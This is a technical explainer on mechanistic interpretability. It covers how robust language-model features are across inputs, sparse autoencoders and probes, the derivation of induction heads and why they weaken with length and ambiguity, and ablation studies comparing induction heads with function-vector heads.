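# Induction heads and context-dependent features in language models: how robust internal features are across inputs

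## Features, circuits and the kinds of robustness

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain those predictions by studying what happens inside the network, not just its inputs and outputs. Researchers describe models in terms of features, which are internal patterns that represent properties of the text, such as what language it is in or whether it concerns money, and mechanisms, which the network's parts carry out together. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, a component that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text.

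Researchers usually identify a feature or mechanism on one kind of input, often short English sentences with a fixed structure, but people use the same models in other languages, on other subjects and in conversations that last for hours. Robustness across inputs is the degree to which a feature or mechanism keeps its meaning and effect when the input changes in a specified way. This matters for safety because several proposals for monitoring or correcting AI systems rely on internal features, and a monitor is of little use if its feature represents something else in the text it screens.

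### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, it might cut "The boat reached the bank" into one token per word. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because it is small enough to analyse in detail, each vector has 768 numbers. The lookup vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence.

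This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

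$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so the final vector at "bank" equals the lookup vector plus everything they have added at that position. Researchers can therefore ask what a single head or MLP contributed.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $t'$:

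$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at $t$. In a model that generates text, $t'$ runs only over the current and earlier positions. A head at "bank" can therefore use the earlier word "boat" to add something like "near water" to the vector for "bank", but it cannot use later words.

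The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Features as directions

Single neurons, the individual numbers in an MLP's hidden layer, are a poor place to look for concepts because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated ones. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features then cannot all lie at right angles, so they share neurons, and a measurement along one feature's direction picks up a little of the others.

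Most work therefore treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, the vectors inside the network. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that the feature causally affect behaviour involving that concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to such directions. If $\phi$ is the direction for "financial institution", the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the output towards that concept. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The weak version holds only that some concepts correspond to directions.

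The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false as stated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The survey objects that hardly anything could refute the weak version, and that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Some of its cases amount to failures of robustness. GloVe word vectors solved 75 per cent of analogy questions (king is to queen as man is to what?) on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one. One study treats "gender" as the step from "king" to "queen", and another treats it as a bias in sentences about nurses, so evidence that one of them is a direction is not evidence about the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis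 Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

### Finding features and testing them

The usual tool for finding features without deciding on them beforehand is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has an encoding step and a decoding step:

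$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one score for every dictionary entry, and there are many more entries than dimensions in $h$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. The common choice called ReLU removes the negative ones, while Top-k keeps only the $k$ largest. What survives is $z$, the list of feature activations, and a feature "fires" when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. In the basic version, training minimises

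$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

so the network pays for inaccurate reconstruction and also for using many features at once. Nothing in this objective mentions meaning. People, or other language models, supply the labels afterwards by reading the passages on which a feature fires most strongly.

When researchers already know which property they want to study, they can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, for example, whether a statement is true. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

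To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene on its activations. In ablation, they disable a component, for instance by replacing its output with zero or its average, and measure what the model can no longer do. An unchanged output is weak evidence that the component was unused, since other components may carry the same information. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. If the activation at "bank" from the boat sentence, copied into "The thief robbed the bank", shifts the next-word predictions towards water, that activation carries the sense of the word. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, to change the model's behaviour. A well-known example subtracts the average activation on requests that a model grants from the average on requests that it refuses, and uses the difference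 to make refusals more or less frequent.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, a quantity called faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Components outside the circuit account for the rest, and they may matter more on other kinds of input.

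### What it means for a feature to stay the same

Suppose someone has labelled a feature "financial institution" and now tests it on new text. The feature may still fire, it may still represent financial institutions, and intervening on it may still have the same effect on the output. One of these can hold while another fails.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that fires both for the cookies people bake and for the cookies that websites store. This feature would look perfectly stable between recipes and privacy notices if we only counted activations. A feature can also fail to fire when the property it detects is present. In a fault known as absorption, a feature for words that start with S can be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction.

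A feature's causal effect has to be tested separately. Park and colleagues (2024) proved that, under a suitable way of measuring angles, the direction that reads a concept is the same as the direction that changes it. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model picks a token. Many studies read and steer in the middle layers, where a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at changing it. Firing is by far the easiest of the three to check, and papers that report "the same features" across inputs have often checked only firing.

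### Ways in which the input can change

The mildest change is one of wording. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so there is little excuse for a feature of meaning to do anything different: it should fire at the corresponding place, stand for the same thing and matter as much to the output. Barez and colleagues propose a score for the causal part. Let $s(x')$ be the effect of intervening on a component when the input is the paraphrase $x'$. For each original sentence the score is

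$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[s(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[s(x')^2]},$$

averaged over all sentences. It equals 1 if the effect is identical on every paraphrase and 0 if the effects cancel out. The score is fairly forgiving. A component with an effect of 3 on one phrasing and 1 on another gets 0.8, although it matters three times as much in the first case.

A change of language or domain is a harder test of a feature, because it replaces most or all of the tokens. Whether the feature should still fire in another language depends on what it represents. A feature for financial institutions should fire on the French "banque" and have the same effect there, but it is not a defect if a feature that detects the English word "bank" doesn't fire. When the domain changes, say from news to legal contracts, the main doubt is whether the feature's label is still accurate, since someone wrote it after looking at examples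 from a particular collection of text.

One can also keep the words and change the surrounding context. This is the only case in which a feature may fail by staying the same. If "bank" now means the side of a river, a feature for financial institutions should no longer activate, but the link between the feature and its concept should remain constant. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) test this by checking whether the strongest SAE feature for a word is the same in two sentences that share a sense and different in two that do not.

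A long conversation adds context gradually. After forty exchanges about flood defences, it makes sense for a model to represent "bank" differently than it did at the start, and the value of a feature that tracks the topic should change. It would be a problem if a direction measured one property in the first exchange and another in the fortieth, or if a steering vector that worked on single prompts no longer had its effect. It is hard to tell from a changed reading alone whether the model has registered something new or the direction now represents a different property.

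Unlike all of these, deliberate manipulation involves someone choosing the input to produce a wrong reading. A feature then has to be reliable on the worst input an opponent can find, rather than on average. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes to a text can alter the SAE's reading while the model's own activations barely change.

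Whether a feature reappears when researchers retrain the model or the SAE is a separate question from whether it behaves consistently across inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed. This is a serious weakness of SAEs, but a feature that one SAE finds and another misses may still be completely consistent across inputs, and a feature that every SAE finds may still respond to two senses of "cookie".

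### When a feature ought to change

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) followed the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small in a paragraph that uses it twice for the financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. They used independent component analysis rather than an SAE. This method looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far from a bell curve as possible, and they labelled these components by hand. At the lookup stage, all four occurrences had identical components, the top one labelled "Bank, Mortgage". An older model of word vectors, described in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), would explain the financial slant. In that model, a word's vector is roughly the average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is.

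The occurrences of "bank" became more distinct in later layers. By layer 10, the first financial "bank" had components labelled "Department" and "Investment", while the "grassy bank" on which a character sits had "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field". No single component separated the money sense from the river sense; the distinction was spread over a mixture of place, posture, grammar and topic. Language models need this context dependence to understand text, because a representation of "bank" that ignored its surroundings would be robust but useless for telling the word's senses apart.

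A reader takes the last occurrence of "bank" to mean a river bank because the sentence continues "of earth holding the river in place", but its components at layer 10 still included "Department" and "Investment". At that point the model had processed only the text up to the word itself, which had just mentioned "counters, accounts, and vaults". The feature was behaving as one should expect given that text, but an interpreter who could see the whole sentence would have recorded an error.

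Components differ in how much text they depend on. Liu and Han shortened each passage to its last token, then its last two, and so on up to eleven, and recorded the shortest piece that returned a component to the fifteen strongest with the same sign. In the early layers, the last token or a few words were usually enough. Deeper layers had more components that needed longer pieces, and those that needed the most text were often most common in the middle of the network. Components with sharply selective activations tended to need less text (the rank correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.50), and earlier work had found that such features are easier to label. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the labels people trust most belong to the features that depend least on context.

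The concern is that a feature's meaning will change in ways the interpreter does not expect, and a better description of the feature sometimes fixes this. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a transformer that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99 per cent. A direction labelled "black" would therefore seem to change meaning every turn, even though it consistently represents "mine".

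## How an induction head works, derived from the weights

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out the mechanism of an induction head from the weights of a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. These weights are the same for every input. The account is precise enough to predict what an induction head should do on untested text, and when it should fail.

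When the current token is A, and B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, suppose a tokenizer splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in a text, the head raises the probability of "urs" after a later "D", and of "ley" after that "urs".

### What a single head can do

Call the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys, values and output $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. They act only in pairs. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier one, the match between query and key is

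$$q_t \cdot k_s = (W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s) = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Here $W_{QK}$ includes the factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The head then adds $\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$ to the residual stream at position $t$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes from those positions.

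We can interpret both matrices by expressing them in terms of tokens. Let $W_E$ be the matrix of lookup vectors and $W_U$ the matrix of output vectors. Then $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is how much attending to $b$ raises the output score of $a$. A head that copies has large entries on the diagonal, where $a$ and $b$ are the same token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read in full.

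A model with one layer can't perform induction. When it reaches the second A, it needs to attend to B, but the stream at B contains only B's lookup vector and perhaps its position. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A have no information in common at that stage. One-layer models learn fixed associations instead, and these are imprecise. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because what it writes depends on "keep" alone.

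### Two heads, one rule

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer supplies the missing information. This previous-token head always attends one position back and copies what it finds there into the current position. Write $z_s$ for the token at position $s$ and $e_z$ for the vector that has a one in the entry for token $z$ and zeros elsewhere. After the first layer, if we ignore the other heads, the stream is

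$$x_s \approx W_E\, e_{z_s} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, e_{z_{s-1}} .$$

The first term represents the token itself, and the second represents the token before it. The residual stream can hold both because a head typically writes to only a small part of it, 64 of 768 dimensions in models of this kind.

The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query from the current token $z_t$ and matches it against these records. When we multiply out its score for position $s$, the term that matters is

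$$e_{z_t}^\top M\, e_{z_{s-1}}, \qquad M = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

$M$ is another table of tokens against tokens. If its diagonal entries are large and the rest are small, the score is high wherever the predecessor recorded at $s$ matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's key.

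In the last step, the induction head copies the token it attends to at position $s$. It applies its output-value matrix to that token, and the large diagonal of $W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} W_E$ raises the token's output score. The head attends to B because of the stored record of the token before B, and uses B's own identity only for the copying.

Take the sequence "A B C A". From the last position the head can attend to all four. Only B has A as its recorded predecessor, so B gets a match score $b$ and the other three positions get 0. With $b = 5$, the attention on B is

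$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx 0.98 ,$$

and the head promotes B almost exclusively. The example simplifies one thing. When a real induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, and so adds next to nothing.

### Do real heads follow the rule?

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check tables too big to read. An eigenvector of $M$ is a mixture of tokens that $M$ multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture tend to match themselves. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but for the induction heads nearly all were positive, in both the matching table and the copying table. This result is informative even though the team had selected these heads for their strong links to the previous-token head, because a strong link could just as well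 have been negative. However, it only describes the average, since a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of which words go together is useless on such text, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this test into a definition. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). For a sequence of $N$ random tokens written out twice, the prefix-matching score is

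$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N} A_{t,\; t-N+1} ,$$

the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens in four copies and averaged over ten such sequences. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the best head scored between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. There is no natural cut-off. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), for instance, counts every head above 0.3.

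A head can score highly and still do things that the simple rule doesn't cover. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe replacing the attention scores of heads in their own two-layer models with idealised versions. They measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head these versions recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent for the first head. For the induction head, the rule "attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token" recovered only about 65 per cent. Matching on the last two tokens as well recovered another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's usefulness unexplained, even in the kind of model that the derivation covers.

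Because of a bug in their code, Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads drew on a single first-layer head. Their corrected analysis shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Does it work for any token?

The derivation does not depend on what tokens mean. If every diagonal entry of the two tables is large, the head should continue a repeated string of nonsense as readily as a repeated sentence, in any language. That condition matters, and theoretical work on "associative memory" shows where it comes from.

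Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as a store of paired vectors:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

If the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, then $v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$, which is the strength of the pair $(u_i, v_j)$. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions satisfy this condition fairly well, since their typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. The matrix also acts on each part of a sum separately, so a position can hold a token, a position vector and a record of the previous token without the three getting mixed up.

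In these terms the whole circuit consists of three stores. The first pairs each position with the one before it. The second pairs each token with the record that the previous-token head makes of it:

$$W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\bigl(W_{OV}^{1}\, w_E(k)\bigr)^\top ,$$

where $w_E(k)$ is the lookup vector of token $k$. (The simplified model fixes the query matrix, so $W_K^2$ does the work of $W_{QK}$.) The third pairs each token found with the same token in the output. If we multiply the second store by 5, we get the match score of 5 in the example above.

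The sum runs over a set $Q$, which contains the tokens that the model has learned to treat as triggers. A token outside $Q$ has no entry in the store and gets no match. Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of characters with the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that certain trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence. The successors changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find them in the context. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, the model predicted their successors with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the induction head was active only for those triggers. When the triggers varied, accuracy was 95 per cent and the head responded to every repeated token. (A one-layer model managed around 55 per cent.)

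A model therefore acquires independence from the particular token through varied training data, and a two-layer architecture doesn't guarantee it. A language model sees most tokens repeat in many different contexts, so its store is probably close to complete for common tokens and less complete for rare ones. The standard test would not reveal this difference, because Olsson and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens when they generated their random sequences.

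A head can also copy some tokens better than others. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. In one representative induction head, the output-value matrix ranked the copied token first for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary. Ordinary language models may do better, and several heads together may cover more tokens than one. Still, a head can have a high average on the diagonal and copy many tokens badly.

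### Why length weakens the match

In a text of $n$ positions with one match, the attention on the matching position is

$$\frac{e^b}{e^b + n - 1} .$$

Each additional position, even one unrelated to the repeated pattern, adds a little to the denominator. The table gives the result for three match scores.

| Positions | $b = 5$ | $b = 10$ | $b = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
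| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

At 1,000 positions and $b = 5$, B still gets about 148 times as much attention as any other single position. But the head raises B's score by roughly an eighth as much as before, and other parts of the model can easily outweigh that.

To keep the attention constant, $b$ must grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same requirement for any single relevant token among many irrelevant ones. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores have fixed upper and lower bounds, every attention weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. These results are about the limit of infinite length, and a model with large enough scores might never get near it in practice. With $b = 20$, the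 attention would still be above 0.99 at a million positions.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested conventional models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences written out twice. They copied less well as the distance between the copies grew, even though the text was no longer than what they had seen in training. Versions with an added copying head were almost perfect at every length. The formula predicts the conventional models' decline, but the experiment does not show whether it came from attention spreading out or from other effects of distance.

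The formula also implies that the number of induction heads we count depends on the length of the test sequence. A head with $b = 5$ would have a prefix-matching score of about 0.44 on 128 random tokens written twice, and about 0.17 on 512 tokens written twice. With a cut-off of 0.3, it would count as an induction head on the first test but not on the second, even though its weights are the same.

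One remedy is to scale the attention scores with the length of the text. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is learned. In our example, the attention on the match becomes $n^{sb}/(n^{sb} + n - 1)$, which approaches 1 as the text grows if $sb > 1$. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds the same logarithmic rate for one class of models, and a slower rate, $\sqrt{\log n}$, if the scores behave like Gaussian noise.

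### How the model represents position

The circuit can also fail at its first step, if the previous-token head fails to identify the previous position. Whether this happens depends on how the model represents position. With absolute encoding, every position has its own vector, and the head has to learn separately that 7 follows 6 and that 200 follows 199. Relative encoding uses the same vector for "one step back" at every position in the text.

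Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, compared absolute and relative positional encoding in a two-layer transformer. In their analysis of a single simplified training step, the association between position $t$ and its predecessor weakens at least as fast as $1/t$ under absolute encoding, partly because triggers tend to first appear early in a sequence. They then trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens. The absolute version failed to learn most of the associations beyond position 128, so it would miss a pattern that first appeared in the second half. The relative version learned over 90 per cent of the associations it needed, and these apply at every position.

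In this model, relative encoding makes the circuit more robust to position but less robust to unfamiliar tokens. The head links "one step back" to each token seen in training, and Wang and Sato note that the mechanism doesn't activate on tokens from outside the training distribution. With absolute encoding, the head attends to the previous position whatever the token is.

It is unclear how far this carries over to current models, many of which use rotary encoding (RoPE). RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their match depends on the distance between them. According to *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), earlier theories of the induction circuit neglected RoPE's contribution. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites a proof by Du and colleagues that RoPE does not separate positions or tokens well at long range. A previous-token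 head attends only one step back, so this long-range problem should not affect it. The induction head may have to find a match thousands of tokens away, so its score $b$ could decline with distance, in addition to the dilution in the table above.

### When the same token has two successors

Now suppose that A has already had two different successors, as in "A B C A D A". Both B and D have A as their recorded predecessor, so both get the score $b$, and the other four positions get 0. With $b = 5$, each receives

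$$\frac{e^5}{2e^5 + 4} \approx 0.49 .$$

A higher match score does not help here, because both scores rise together. Even with $b = 10$, the attention on each match is just under one half. Sharper attention therefore fixes the weakness caused by length but not the one caused by ambiguity.

If B has followed A three times and D once, B gets about three quarters of the attention. Wang and Sato show what this does to the output when matching is strong. Let $f(v)$ be the number of times $v$ has followed A in the text, $\pi(v \mid A)$ the probability that $v$ follows A in the training data, and $\tau$ the strength of copying. For a text that does not begin with A, the output score of $v$ is approximately

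$$\log \pi(v \mid A) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')} .$$

With $\tau = 4$, the three-to-one split adds 3 to B's score and 1 to D's. The model will output B unless D is more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as B to follow A in the training data. The model can therefore follow a repeated pattern with one pair of words and fail to follow the same pattern with another, even if the induction head is unchanged, because the first term comes from a different part of the model.

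They tested this with prompts that paired a capital city with two words the model had not learned to associate with it. As predicted, the model's answer switched from one word to the other when the two appeared about equally often. Sometimes the model gave neither word and answered from its training instead. This was more common when the two words were equally frequent, which fits the formula, since neither word then gets more than half the boost. But it was also more common when one word had almost all the occurrences, where the formula predicts the opposite.

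Matching on more tokens can resolve the ambiguity. After "Mr Smith smiled. Mrs Smith frowned. Mr Smith", matching on "Smith" alone finds both "smiled" and "frowned", but matching on "Mr" as well favours "smiled". If the second match adds 2 to the score, "smiled" gets about 0.88 of the attention. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match on any fixed number of preceding tokens, given two heads in the first layer and either MLPs or normalisation before the second. Such matching is presumably part of what the Redwood researchers saw when longer matches improved their approximation.

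*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) describes an induction circuit that was adapted from matching exact tokens to matching whole categories. Every record of the right category then became a candidate for attention, and earlier context determined the choice by altering the keys. An induction head that generalises from exact words to meanings should therefore work on more kinds of text, but it also has more candidates to choose between.

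In a random string of zeros and ones, each digit has followed each digit about equally often, so matching a single token doesn't help predict the next one. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) trained models to copy such strings of up to length 100 and tested them on much longer ones. The models generalised best with an encoding that lays text out in two dimensions, so that a token and its copy are always the same number of steps apart. They could then copy by position without matching content.

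### Larger models

The exact derivation covers attention-only models with two layers. Widely used language models have many more layers, and MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its matrices, so we cannot multiply everything into a single table as we did for $M$. When an induction head in a deep model forms its query, the stream contains more than a token and a record of its predecessor. Olsson and colleagues said in 2022 that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

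This is why induction heads are now usually defined by their behaviour on random repeated text. The definition applies to models of any size, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position vector, and the induction head uses that vector to attend one position later. Such a head could get the same prefix-matching score as one that uses K-composition. But it relies on position vectors in the residual stream, so it would probably fail on different inputs, for example at positions that were rare in training.

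The derivation suggests how induction might extend beyond exact repetition. If $M$ also had large entries for pairs such as "bank" and "banque", the same circuit would find the French word's successor, and with a similar change to the copying table it could output that successor's English equivalent. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models work in roughly this way, and gave examples of heads that copy random text and also help with translation. They could not demonstrate this from the weights, so the evidence for larger models has to come from experiments, such as removing the heads and seeing which abilities the model loses.

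## Removing attention heads: copying, meaning and tasks

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is improvement at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The hypothesis covers copying based on similar earlier text as well as exact repetition. If it were true, the same heads would matter whether a prompt contained a repeated name, a translation exercise or a list of worked examples.

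Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments linking induction heads to in-context learning, based on 34 models and more than 50,000 removals of heads. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning abruptly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. Removing induction heads from small models took away much of their in-context learning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random tokens also did more abstract work, which the known mechanism could plausibly support. The measurements looked similar in small and large models.

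One of the abstract heads handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model predicted the number, this head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

The researchers considered the removals their strongest evidence, but they had no removal results for their full-scale models. Their evidence for those models was correlational, and they acknowledged a rival explanation. The abrupt improvement might occur when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then appear alongside other mechanisms that also contribute to the improvement.

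### Two measures of in-context learning

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Let $L_t$ be the average loss on the $t$-th token of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. This quantity is now called the token-loss difference:

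$$D = L_{50} - L_{500} .$$

(They subtracted in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.) In their models, $D$ rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short stretch of training. A value of 0.4 means the correct token's probability is typically about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

Much of this gain comes from copying repeated text. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. Copying also made it worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

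The other common measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. For the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the correct answer is "late". Olsson and colleagues preferred the token-loss difference because it covers everything that context contributes to prediction, and they expected it to correlate with performance on particular tasks.

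### Function-vector heads

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that models form a compact representation of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Todd et al. traced it to particular attention heads, called function-vector heads, whose average outputs add up to a function vector. When researchers insert the vector for antonyms into a prompt without examples, the model tends to answer with an antonym.

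Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2). They scored heads for induction with the standard test, which measures attention on repeated random text, using sequences of 50 tokens written twice and averaging over 1,000 sequences.

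The function-vector score takes three steps. They first averaged the output of a head $a$ over many prompts for one task $t$, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might read "hot: short, tall: cold, early:" and no longer show the task. Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with $\bar a^{\,t}$ and recorded how much the probability of the right answer $y$ went up:

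$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] .$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. A head with a high score carries enough information about the task to partly offset the damage to the examples.

The induction and function-vector scores select mostly different heads. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, seven of the twelve models had no head in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three heads out of about twenty. The scores are still correlated, since in most models function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

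This correlation makes a simple removal experiment misleading, because removing the top 10 per cent of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

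Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. With exclusion, in models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did considerable harm. The gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. They mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, so a study of only very small models would have reached a conclusion that does not hold for larger ones.

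However, this exclusion leaves in place the heads that do both jobs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do these tasks without its purely inductive heads, but not that induction contributes nothing when a function-vector head performs it.

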